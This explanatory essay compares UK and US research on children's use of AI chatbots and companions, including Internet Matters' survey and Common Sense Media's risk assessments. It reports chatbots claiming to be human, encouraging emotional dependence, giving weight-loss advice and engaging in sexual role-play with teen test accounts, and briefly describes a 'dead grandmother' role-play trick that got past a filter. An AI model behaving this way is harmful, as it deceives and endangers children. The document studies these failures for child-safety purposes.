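# Internet Matters' "Me, Myself and AI" and the debate on children and AI companions

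## What Internet Matters studied, found and recommended

Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) is a study of how children in the UK aged 9 to 17 use AI chatbots for schoolwork, advice and company. An AI chatbot is a program that converses using a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text similar to what people write. Chatbots of this kind reached the general public when the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. By the spring of 2025, nearly two-thirds of the children in the Internet Matters survey had used one.

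People who worry about children using AI companions disagree over the remedy. Some, including Internet Matters, want companies to redesign chatbots so that children can use them safely. Others want to keep under-18s off chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, takes this second view and rates the risk of such products to minors "unacceptable".

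### The organisation and its funders

Internet Matters is a not-for-profit organisation that gives parents, carers and teachers free advice on children's safety online. Four British broadband providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, founded it in May 2014. The organisation says on its page *Our partners and supporters* that its partners' "support and investment" is critical to its free advice. Its 2024/25 impact report, *Because children deserve a safe digital world* (2025), lists ten partners: Sky, Virgin Media O2, BT/EE, TalkTalk, Roblox, Tesco Mobile, TikTok, the games company EA, Samsung and Three.

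None of those ten makes a chatbot that the researchers tested, but Internet Matters counts Google and Meta among its collaborators, and both companies run chatbots that many children use. By 2026 it also listed as supporting organisations Bark and Qustodio, which sell parental-control software, and Verifymy, which sells age checks. These links don't change the survey's figures, but they are relevant to the recommendations, which include parental controls and age checks.

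### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot built to act as a friend, partner or character. Replika gives users a digital companion whose looks, voice and personality they can choose. On Character.AI, users create and talk to characters based on fiction or real life. The service was notorious by 2025 because a mother in Florida had sued the company over her teenage son's suicide. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are designed for many tasks. My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It answers questions like an assistant but appears in the app as another friend, often at the top of the child's chat list.

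A chatbot's intended purpose is a poor guide to how children use it. A 15-year-old girl in Internet Matters' focus groups used Replika, a companion chatbot, to help her redecorate her bedroom and decide how to wear her hair to school. A 17-year-old girl asked ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, about situations she did not know how to handle and did not want to bother anyone else with. The second girl's use is closer to companionship use, which means talking to any chatbot for friendship, company or emotional support.

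### How the researchers worked

The research ran from March to July 2025. The survey data came from Internet Matters Pulse, which the organisation runs twice a year with samples meant to represent the UK. In April and May, 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17 took part. In June the researchers held four one-hour focus groups with 27 children aged 13 to 17. Because all 27 used chatbots regularly, their remarks illustrate how keen users think but cannot be used to estimate how common a habit is. Four interviews with experts from the AI sector helped shape the recommendations.

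The last part was user testing, in which researchers posed as two invented children and recorded what the chatbots produced. "Elizabeth" was 15, and "Ben" was 12 but signed up as 14 because the services set a minimum age of 13. The researchers wrote to ChatGPT, My AI and Character.AI every day for 17 days, using wiped second-hand phones. The topics included homework, bullying, dangerous dares, body image, sex and relationships, and contact from strangers. A child counsellor advised on the questions so that they would resemble what children of those ages ask.

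### What the survey found

Several of the best-known figures describe only children who had used a chatbot, so the table gives the base for each percentage, meaning the group of respondents it was calculated from.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had used at least one AI chatbot | 64% | All 1,000 children |
| Had used ChatGPT | 43% | All 1,000 children |
| Had used Character.AI | 8% | All 1,000 children |
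| Had used Replika | 2% | All 1,000 children |
| Used a chatbot for schoolwork | 42% | 638 chatbot users |
| Used one to seek advice | 23% | 638 chatbot users |
| Used one for "just chatting" | 18% | 638 chatbot users |
| Used one because they "wanted a friend" | 6% | 638 chatbot users |
| Agreed that it is like talking to a friend | 35% | Chatbot users (base in doubt, see below) |
| Agreed that they use one because they have no one else to speak to | 12% | Chatbot users (base in doubt, see below) |
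| Felt confident that a chatbot's advice is true | 51% | Chatbot users |
| Had no concerns about following its advice | 40% | Chatbot users |

Much of the gap between 6% and 35% comes from how the questions were asked. When Internet Matters asked children why they had talked to a chatbot, about 38 of the 638 users (6%) gave wanting a friend as a reason. When it asked whether they agreed that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend, 35% did. A child can agree with that statement because the replies are chatty and warm, without looking for friendship. The 35% is good evidence of how these products feel to use, but the smaller figures are a better guide to how many children use them for company.

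The table also shows that about 80 children had used Character.AI and 20 had used Replika, so at most 100 had used either of the survey's two companion apps. But about 223 children (35% of 638) likened a chatbot to a friend. More than half of them must therefore have had in mind ChatGPT, My AI or some other product, and a rule that covered only companion apps would miss them.

A further 36% of users were unsure whether they should be concerned about following a chatbot's advice, and 58% thought using a chatbot was better than searching for something themselves. Internet Matters calls this misplaced confidence. That is fair for advice about health or safety, but the question did not separate such advice from help with a hairstyle or a message to a friend, where a lack of concern is reasonable.

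### The vulnerable children

The finding that has drawn the most concern is that, among children who use chatbots, 16% of vulnerable children had talked to one because they wanted a friend, compared with 4% of other children. The report's definition of vulnerable children includes those who have an education, health and care plan (a legal document setting out the support a child in England must receive), get special educational needs support, or have a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help.

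These percentages represent only about 21 of the 133 vulnerable users and about 20 of the 499 others. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/133), or about 6 percentage points, for the vulnerable children and a little under 2 points for the others. The true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22% in the first group and from 2% to 6% in the second.

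These ranges do not overlap, so the data support a difference between the groups, but its size is much less certain. The gap of 12 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the ratio could be anywhere from roughly two to seven. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, which polling companies can rarely obtain, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. It is safe to say that vulnerable children who use chatbots are more likely to want a friend from them, but "four times more likely" is the middle of a wide range.

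Internet Matters wrote in its press release that one in six vulnerable children use chatbots because they wanted a friend. It did not mention that this was one in six of the vulnerable children who use chatbots. Among all 188 vulnerable children in the survey, the share was about 11%.

A second comparison looks firmer, because the numbers are bigger. Half of the vulnerable children agreed that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend, against 31% of the others, and 23% against 9% said they had no one else to speak to. But the report's chart is inconsistent. Its label limits it to children who had used a chatbot, of whom there were only 638, yet the bases it gives are 188 and 802, which add up to 990, nearly the whole sample. Either the printed bases are wrong, or the percentages include children who had never used a chatbot. The published results don't show which, because 50% and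 31% average out at about 35% with either set of bases. The gap between the groups is too wide for chance to explain in either case, but it is unclear how many children the headline figure of 35% describes. It would be about 220 if the figure covers only users and about 350 if it covers the larger group.

### What the user testing found

None of the three chatbots checked a user's age beyond asking for it, and some products on the market did not even require a login. Filtering was inconsistent. My AI once produced a sexually explicit description for the 15-year-old's profile, and another time left out most of the detail. Soon after sign-up, Character.AI recommended a character with a sexually demeaning description to the same profile, although the company had promised on its safety pages to keep such characters from teenagers.

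Answers about eating and weight varied just as widely. ChatGPT linked to Childline, a British helpline for children. My AI declined to go into specifics but named no particular source of help. A character on Character.AI began giving advice on rapid weight loss before a filter cut it off. It then generated a complaint that the filter removed things that were not really dangerous. Internet Matters also recorded a character that messaged the child unprompted the next day to ask how she was feeling, and another that claimed to remember feeling trapped at the child's age. Because a program has no childhood, this last claim is the report's clearest evidence for the worry about blurred boundaries.

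Parents had little control over their children's use of these chatbots. ChatGPT had no parental controls at the time. Character.AI could email parents a summary of how long their child had spent on it and which characters they had talked to, but parents couldn't block a character. Snapchat let parents turn off My AI for their child, but not see or filter the conversations.

Internet Matters acknowledges several limits to these tests. Two invented profiles cannot reflect the variety of real children, so it calls the results indicative. Adults typed the questions and may not write as children do. The testing was too short to catch slow changes in how a chatbot behaves, and it left out the friends, moods and surroundings that shape a real conversation. Private browsing and new SIM cards also gave the chatbots less personal data than they would normally have. The tests show that these failures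 could happen to a child, but they don't measure how often they do.

That list covers only the user testing. The survey also has limits. Children described their own habits at a single point in time, and the report does not measure whether chatbots had made anyone's life better or worse. The survey cannot show whether vulnerable children turn to chatbots because they are lonely and get some relief, or whether chatbots are making them lonelier. Internet Matters says the long-term effects are unknown.

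### The case for redesign

The report's argument starts from the fact that children already use chatbots. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had used one, although most services set a minimum age of 13. Many children benefit. Some in the focus groups described practising Spanish with a chatbot when nobody at home spoke it, and finding ways to cope with exam stress. Internet Matters wants to avoid a repeat of social media, which it says companies built without children in mind. They added safeguards after harm had occurred and for years left it mainly to families to protect children.

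Internet Matters recommends safety by design, which means building protections into a product from the start. A seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old would get different information and features from the same chatbot. If a child raised a sensitive subject, the chatbot would direct them to a trusted service in their own country. Parents would have content filters, time limits, a summary of use, and alerts when a child asked about something worrying. Internet Matters also says companies should re-evaluate products already on the market and, where necessary, pause development until they have assessed and reduced the risks.

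Much of this depends on knowing which users are children, so Internet Matters wants the government to require strong age assurance on every chatbot not built for children. Strong age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age that goes beyond asking for it. Internet Matters also wants ministers to clarify how the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires online services to protect children, applies to chatbots, which was uncertain in 2025. It recommends that regulators enforce the existing code on children's data and that the government consider new legislation on AI.

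For schools, the report proposes lessons about AI at every stage of the curriculum, with training for teachers and official guidance on which tools are safe in a classroom. The survey supports this recommendation well. Only 57% of children had talked about AI with a teacher or their school, and the figure was lower in households earning between £10,000 and £50,000 (48%) than in those earning more (64%). Parents do not make up for this at home. Although 62% of parents worried about the accuracy of what AI produces, only 34% of those who had talked to their child about AI, or about a fifth of all parents surveyed, had discussed how to judge whether its output was true.

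Internet Matters does not propose a ban in the report, and it warns that restrictions and bans can sometimes push children towards riskier digital spaces, including small services with no moderation. This is a serious objection to any age limit that children can easily get round, but the evidence for it is thin. Internet Matters argues from social media, citing its own research into what children think of restrictions there, which did not measure where children went after a restriction. The warning also applies to some degree to its own proposals, because strict age checks on the well-known chatbots would give some children the same reason to look elsewhere. Internet Matters does not settle whether any redesign could make a product built to imitate friendship suitable for a child, and asks for long-term research instead.

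### What Internet Matters has published since

The next large survey appeared in March 2026 in Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026), the fifth edition of an annual index. Researchers questioned 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September and October 2025. Of the children, 68% used at least one AI app or platform and 53% used ChatGPT. The rise in ChatGPT use from 43% is probably real, but the two surveys differ in age range and in the products they asked about. Gemini use was 24%, down from 32% in the spring, which is unlikely to be a true decline.

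The index also describes the earlier 64% as children who are "regularly engaging" with chatbots, but that figure counted children who had ever used one. Eight in ten users reported weekly use, so the share of all children using chatbots regularly was closer to half. Vulnerable children made up 33% of the new sample, compared with 19% in the spring, although the stated definition was the same, so comparisons between vulnerable children in the two surveys need care. The index called the lack of safeguards on popular chatbots an immediate priority for government.

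In May 2026 Internet Matters (2026) went further in its response to a consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It asked the government to bring all AI chatbots under the children's safety duties of the Online Safety Act, and to make companies set minimum ages according to risk, justify them with evidence and enforce them. It still opposed a blanket ban on social media for children. But for chatbots that offer companionship, romance or emotionally responsive conversation, it now thought higher minimum ages "likely to be appropriate", and it wanted restrictions on features including sexual roleplay, memory that lasts between conversations, and personalised advice on sensitive topics.

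In a Pulse survey that the response cites, 74% of parents wanted a minimum age of 13 or above for AI chatbots, 27% chose 16 or 17, and 10% thought no child should have access. But in separate research with 1,270 parents of children aged 9 to 16, 53% regarded AI chatbots as safe for their child and 18% as unsafe. The response brings Internet Matters closer to those who would keep children off AI companions altogether, though it does not specify what the higher minimum age should be.

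## Common Sense Media's case for keeping under-18s off AI companions

In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), a year before Internet Matters' consultation response, Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use any AI companion. It rated three of them "unacceptable" for minors in risk assessments, its term for product reviews that end in a risk rating, published on 30 April 2025. The three were Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, an app on which users create companions with their own backstories. Only Character.AI admitted teenagers at the time, so for the other two the recommendation amounted to enforcing a rule they already had.

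### How the testers reached "unacceptable"

Common Sense Media made the assessments with the Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation at Stanford's medical school. For the *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, testers set up accounts for fictional users aged 14 to adult and talked to characters by text and voice. They looked for harms that earlier research had recorded in interactions between people and chatbots: sexual misconduct and violence, manipulation, misinformation, verbal abuse, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm.

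Character.AI's text filters blocked many prompts from teenage accounts but missed subtler conversations. Obvious references to self-harm usually brought up a suicide hotline or another suitable reply. For some testers, switching to voice mode seemed to remove the teenage protections altogether, and characters then took part in sexual role-play with an account with a stated age of 14. On every test account, characters claimed several times to be real, to have feelings or to do things that only people do. A notice under each chat stated that the character was not a person, but the testers soon stopped noticing it.

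Common Sense Media rates products against eight principles, on a risk scale that runs from minimal through low, moderate and high to unacceptable. Character.AI scored "unacceptable" on children's safety, effectiveness and human connection, "high" on four other principles and "moderate" on one. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the arm of Common Sense Media that has run the tests since 2026, explains the current method in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Reviewers base the overall rating on how serious a harm would be and how likely it is, rather than averaging the scores. A harm with severe consequences rates "high" if it is unlikely and "unacceptable" if it is any more likely than that.

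Under that rule a product can fail on a few serious, repeatable faults, which is reasonable when a child could die. But applying the rule still requires judging how likely harm is, and this kind of testing is poor evidence of that. Some of the prompts were tricks for getting round filters. In one, the tester asked a character to play a dead grandmother who used to recite dangerous instructions at bedtime. The filter blocked the answer in text, but the character gave it in voice mode. This shows that the filter can be bypassed, but not how many 14-year-olds would discover how. The claims to be human are stronger evidence, because they appeared on every account. The assessment also lists several cases as documented harms, although they came from lawsuits that no court had yet tried.

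### The argument for precaution

Common Sense Media argues that companies selling companions need users to come back, so they build products that form an emotional bond and agree with whatever the user says. Adolescents are especially open to this because their brains are still developing and they are trying out identities, testing limits and acting on impulse. It also argues that the protections meant for them are easy to get past, and that since nobody yet knows the long-term effects, waiting to find out would mean letting children be harmed first. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the Brainstorm Lab, called for "preventive action rather than just reactive measures".

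It is less clear whether the exclusion is meant to be temporary. Vasan said children should stay away until there are stronger safeguards, and Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* limits its verdict to companions "in their current form". Under either statement, a safer product could be acceptable. But Common Sense Media also argues that a companion's benefits cannot be separated from its harms, and wants reviewers to look at emotional dependency as well as the topics a chatbot will discuss. If attachment is itself the harm, content filters won't remove it, and a product redesigned to avoid attachment would hardly be a companion. The assessments don't list the safeguards that would earn a companion a better rating.

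Common Sense Media acknowledges that characters on Character.AI could help a teenager think through peer pressure, write stories or raise a subject the teenager was not ready to discuss with anyone else. It is more sceptical that companions reduce loneliness. One study that companion companies often cite lasted a week, and its control group, who had no companion, followed a similar pattern. Another surveyed students who used Replika in late 2021, when the app did not initiate intimate relationships, although Common Sense Media's testers later found it doing so.

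These are fair criticisms, but the evidence Common Sense Media sets against the two studies also has a weakness. It comes from a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. Lonely people may simply use a chatbot more. The case for exclusion therefore rests on what the products did in tests and on what is known about adolescence, not on a measurement of harm across the children who use them.

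### The same product in two sets of tests

Common Sense Media and Internet Matters tested Character.AI around the same time. Both found that it checked ages only by asking and filtered content inconsistently, and both recorded characters that claimed to have human experiences. ParentsTogether Action (2025) later logged 173 instances of what it classed as emotional manipulation and addiction, including characters that demanded more of a child's time or claimed to feel abandoned. It did not compare this count with ordinary use, but the count makes the other two groups' results hard to dismiss as accidents.

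Internet Matters used only two profiles in its tests and asked the sort of questions children ask, which is closer to how children ordinarily use chatbots. Common Sense Media used accounts of more ages, though it does not state how many, and pushed characters towards sexual violence, crime and drug use to see whether they would refuse. This method is better at finding rare and serious failures.

That explains some of the difference in tone, but not the different conclusions. Both organisations saw protections fail. Internet Matters asked companies to fix them while children kept using the products, whereas Common Sense Media wanted children kept off the products until then.

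### From companion apps to ChatGPT

Common Sense Media soon applied its tests to chatbots that many more children use.

| Date | What was assessed | Rating for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Character.AI, Nomi, Replika | Unacceptable |
| August 2025 | Meta AI | Unacceptable |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT | High |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, for mental health support | Unacceptable |
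| January 2026 | Grok | Unacceptable |
| March 2026 | Claude | Moderate |
| July 2026 | Google Search's AI features | Unacceptable |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT, including its teen mode | Unacceptable |

Meta AI, which was open to users from the age of 13 (Common Sense Media, 2025), failed as both an assistant and a companion. In October, Common Sense Media (2025) credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress", including new parental controls, and called it valuable for learning and creativity. It still advised teenagers not to use ChatGPT for companionship or mental health support, partly because the protections weakened in long conversations and alerts to parents often arrived more than a day late. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) found that four leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other signs of mental illness.

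The most informative test came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, which added protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) had already put a large set of prompts to ChatGPT that summer, and they repeated them after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. Of these, 168 tested how ChatGPT behaves when a teenager treats it as a person. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, the model should not imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence, but most replies were much the same as before the launch. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times that they didn't have to stop. But it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch.

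The results on crises were more mixed than the rating suggests. Psychiatrists picked 201 prompts that called for a hotline, a professional or some other medical help. ChatGPT offered at least one of these 77% of the time before the launch and 74% after, a difference of about six replies. It named a hotline less often (23%, down from 33%) but more often encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%). The institute requires 95% on clear disclosures of a crisis, and ChatGPT fell well short in both rounds. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the changes.

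OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that many of the tests of parental alerts took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours required and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts fell into each group, which weakens the finding that explicit talk of suicide produced no alert on new accounts. OpenAI also said its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s. None of the objections Fried reports deals with the friend-like language, the finding that matters most for companionship use.

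The 2026 review used harder tests and merged two previously separate assessments, one of which had already given ChatGPT's mental health support the lowest rating. The change from "high" to "unacceptable" therefore does not mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous within a year.

### Who pays for the tests

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The institute's page *We're crash-testing AI* lists Anthropic (which makes Claude), the OpenAI Foundation (OpenAI's non-profit arm) and Pinterest among its funders. Other funders include the Walton Family Foundation, the Bezos Family Foundation and several financiers. The institute acknowledges that it tests some of its funders' products and says it has full editorial independence. Companies see its findings before publication and can correct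 facts, but cannot approve or edit the work.

This is a closer tie than any between Internet Matters and the makers of the chatbots it tested. The ratings do not consistently favour funders, since ChatGPT has the lowest possible rating. Claude has a less severe rating, but Common Sense Media published it before the institute's launch. Eight entries are too few to test for bias, and the ratings depend on reviewers' judgement as well as test scores.

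Common Sense Media tells parents to keep children off AI companions, but it has also backed rules about how companies design chatbots. In January 2026 it announced that it and OpenAI would jointly support a California ballot measure, replacing their rival proposals (Common Sense Media, 2026). The measure would require companies to use age assurance and to prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

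### Exclusion or redesign

Internet Matters warns that bans could push children towards unmoderated services. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that bans also cut children off from useful tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) regards blanket bans and age verification as failed ideas borrowed from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

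A child who loses access to Character.AI might look for an unmoderated copy, but might equally turn to ChatGPT. Common Sense Media suggested in April 2025 that a standard assistant may be less risky than a companion for a teenager who wants someone to listen. If most children switched to standard assistants, keeping them off companions could reduce harm even if they still used AI for companionship. Neither Common Sense Media nor Internet Matters has data on where children go. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, which gave researchers a chance to find out.

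Common Sense Media's side replies that redesign has not been shown to work, and ChatGPT for Teens partly supports this. A company with ample resources wrote rules against friend-like behaviour, but in tests its chatbot still behaved like a friend. The same tests showed that a company can enforce a ban on sexual role-play. Other products have done better in a crisis. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), which covers tests of five therapy apps, rates one popular app "unacceptable" but also identifies a safer design. It reports that apps built for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Redesign has therefore had some success with forbidden content and emergencies, and much less with attachment. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, proposes addressing attachment directly,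 by treating a chatbot's human-like behaviour as something designers can limit.

Excluding under-18s is no better proven, because it depends on knowing users' ages. The institute's testers used ChatGPT accounts with a registered age of 19 for seven days and repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts into teen mode. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to prove that the system fails, but a child could still use the adult version in the meantime. The institute proposes treating all users as under-age until they prove otherwise, which would require adults to verify their age too.

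A ban on companion apps would also leave under-18s free to use general-purpose chatbots as companions. In 2025 Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use chatbots that way. In October 2026 it called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. That would end the practice on only one product, and teenagers would lose the help with learning that Common Sense Media had praised a year earlier. Internet Matters would instead put every chatbot under legal safety duties and restrict particular features for children.

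Rules about features have a practical advantage, because nobody has to decide which products count as companions. That definition is already in dispute. The Markup (2025) reported that business groups opposing a California bill wanted a clearer one. The two organisations have moved close together on features. Internet Matters wants restrictions on sexual role-play and lasting memory, and the institute wants OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from implying to teenagers that it has feelings or is always available. They still disagree about whether teenagers should be able to use ChatGPT while OpenAI makes those changes.

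## How many children use chatbots for company

In spring 2025, while Internet Matters was surveying children in the UK, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In the Internet Matters survey, only 8% of children had used Character.AI and 2% had used Replika. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two surveys asked.

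### Where 72% and 8% come from

Internet Matters gave children a list of named chatbots and counted those who answered "I've used this before" for each. Common Sense Media gave teenagers a definition of AI companions and asked how often they interacted with them. The definition described digital friends or characters built for conversations that feel "personal and meaningful", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, and the first example of what people do with companions was chatting about their day. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could therefore truthfully report having used an AI companion. In Internet Matters' UK survey, the same teenager would have been counted only among the 43% who had used ChatGPT.

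Age explains much less of the gap. The UK sample started at 9 and the American one at 13. If the 1,000 UK children were spread evenly across ages 9 to 17, about 556 of them were 13 or older. Even if all 80 or so Character.AI users were in that group, they would make up about 14% of it, which is still 58 points below the American figure.

An Australian survey allows a comparison at the same ages. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, in February and March 2026. The researchers also used a list of products, which they sorted into assistants and companions by how companies marketed them. They found that 8% of all the children, and 10% of those aged 13 to 17, had used a companion. The difference in country and the ten months between the surveys are unlikely to explain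 much of the gap between 10% and 72%.

Michael Robb, who co-wrote the American report, had doubts about the 72% figure. Klein (2025) reported in *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, although he thought a lot of them were probably still using companions. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers how they used or viewed companions, the most common answer, at 46%, was "as a tool or program", which supports his suspicion because the definition had excluded homework helpers. But a teenager might also regard a Character.AI character as just a program, so this doesn't prove that the figure is inflated.

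The same children answered all the questions in the Australian survey, so its results show how much the estimate depends on the definition of companionship use. About 4% of the children surveyed had used a chatbot because they wanted a friend, 8% had used a companion product, and about 43% had used some chatbot for a personal purpose. The 43% figure is much too broad a measure of companionship use, because Herbert and colleagues count advice about physical health as personal. The activities closest to companionship are hanging out or chatting with a chatbot about shared interests (about 13% of all children) and talking to one about feelings or problems (about 17%). Some children did both, so the combined share must lie between 17% and 31%. That range is a better estimate of companionship use than either 8% or 72%, though it includes children who had done these things only once.

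### How many wanted a friend

Surveys that ask about friendship itself get much more similar answers. The most recent figure comes from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom questioned 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online safety education service.

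| Survey | Country and date | Ages | What the children reported | Share and base | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | UK, April–May 2025 | 9–17 | Talked to a chatbot because "I wanted a friend" | 6% of 638 chatbot users | About 4% |
| Common Sense Media | US, April–May 2025 | 13–17 | Use or view AI companions "as a friend or best friend" | 9% of all 1,060 teenagers | 9% |
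| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, February–March 2026 | 10–17 | Used a chatbot because "I wanted a friend" | 5% of 1,539 chatbot users | About 4% |
| Ofcom | UK, August–September 2026 | 8–17 | Used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% of chatbot users | About 7% at most |

The two 9% figures are shares of different groups. The American one is a share of all teenagers surveyed, including the 28% who had never used a companion. If everyone who chose that answer was a user, they made up about 13% of users (95 of 758). The American question covered how teenagers view companions as well as what they do with them.

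Ofcom's wording is broader than the other three, because a child can want someone to talk to without wanting a friend. Internet Matters listed "just chatting" (18%) and "emotional help or therapy" (3%) as separate reasons, and some children may have chosen those instead of friendship. The two UK figures therefore don't show that companionship use rose from 6% to 9% in a year.

An earlier Ofcom report from 2026 gave a higher figure. According to DIGIT, it found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", and 56% used AI at all. If both are percentages of all children, about a fifth of AI users had used it this way, twice the proportion in November. The proportion is unlikely to have halved within a year, so the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded or which children the percentages cover.

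The format of the question matters too, as it did within the Internet Matters survey. In the UK, 12% agreed with the statement that they had no one else to speak to. In Australia, 6% of users picked a similar statement from about 20 possible reasons.

Some surveys cannot measure how common the use of AI companions is. The *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* covered 1,009 people aged 13 to 18 in November 2025, all of whom already used companions.

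### Chatbot use in 2026

General chatbot use is easier to measure, and by 2026 most children in all three countries had tried a chatbot. In March, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and 67% said they had used one. The share was 58% among those aged 9 to 12 and 77% among those aged 16 and 17. In a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children of the same ages, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 65% had used AI in their free time, including 36% of 9-year-olds.

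Ofcom's figure for the UK is 81%, but accounts of the survey differ on the ages that figure covers. Children of the Digital Age gives it as the share of internet users aged 8 to 17 who had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same percentage for ages 11 to 17. The age range could change the figure by several percentage points. In the American survey from March, leaving out the under-13s raises the share who had used a chatbot from 67% to about 73%.

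Another British survey produced a much lower figure. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 60% of 2,087 teenagers polled by Survation currently used generative AI. A teenager who tried a chatbot in the spring and gave it up would count in Ofcom's figure but not in Survation's. Survation also found that the share who had used AI for schoolwork rose from 29% in 2023 to 51% in 2026.

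Most of this use has little to do with company, but it can lead children to seek company from a chatbot. Herbert and colleagues asked children who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT how soon they had started doing so. 9% said the first time they used it, 34% said after a few times and 35% said after many. These figures rely on children's memories, but they suggest that children who start using a chatbot for homework can gradually come to confide in it.

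### Trust in advice and time with friends

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, half of American teenagers distrusted advice from AI companions, whereas 51% of the chatbot users Internet Matters surveyed in the UK felt confident that a chatbot's advice was true. These results conflict less than they seem to. The distrustful half included teenagers who trusted companions "a little", while 27% of teenagers trusted them somewhat and 23% quite a bit or completely. Common Sense Media also included teenagers who had never used a companion, and they probably trust companions less than users do. Internet Matters asked only users, and it asked about chatbots of every kind.

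The American survey also found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted companions' advice at least quite a bit, compared with 20% of older teenagers. This is a reason to worry about younger children, whom the survey left out. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, only 35% of respondents knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

Of the 758 companion users in the 2025 survey, 80% spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. Time spent is weaker evidence of what teenagers prefer than satisfaction is, because most of them see friends at school whether or not they choose to. Among all the teenagers, 67% found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends, 21% found them about the same, and 10% found them more satisfying. Klein wrote that about a third of users found companions more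 satisfying, but that figure included those who saw no difference.

A third of users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person, and about half of those had done so only once or twice. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, described a generation "replacing human connection with machines" in the press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The report concluded that most teenagers were not using companions as substitutes for relationships, and its figures support that conclusion better than they support Steyer's description.

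Similarly, in the March 2026 survey, 56% of children said they would go first to a trusted adult to discuss feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. But among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would go first to a chatbot, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Companionship use may therefore be uncommon overall but concentrated among children who are struggling.

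### Uncomfortable and inappropriate experiences

Estimates of how many children have had a bad experience with a chatbot range from 17% to 34%.

| Survey | Base | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 758 companion users aged 13–17 | Ever felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 823 chatbot users aged 9–17 | A chatbot said or showed something that felt wrong or unsuitable for their age | 17% |
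| Herbert and colleagues, 2026 | 1,539 chatbot users aged 10–17 | At least one of a list of potentially harmful or inappropriate interactions | 20% |

The fall from 34% to 17% does not show that chatbots became safer, because a reply can make a teenager uncomfortable without being unsuitable for their age, and the later survey included children who had used a chatbot only for homework. The Australian researchers also asked about feelings, and 14% of users said a chatbot had made them feel unsafe or uncomfortable at least some of the time, less than half the American figure for a similar feeling. Conversations with companions may be riskier, but the questions differ too much to be sure.

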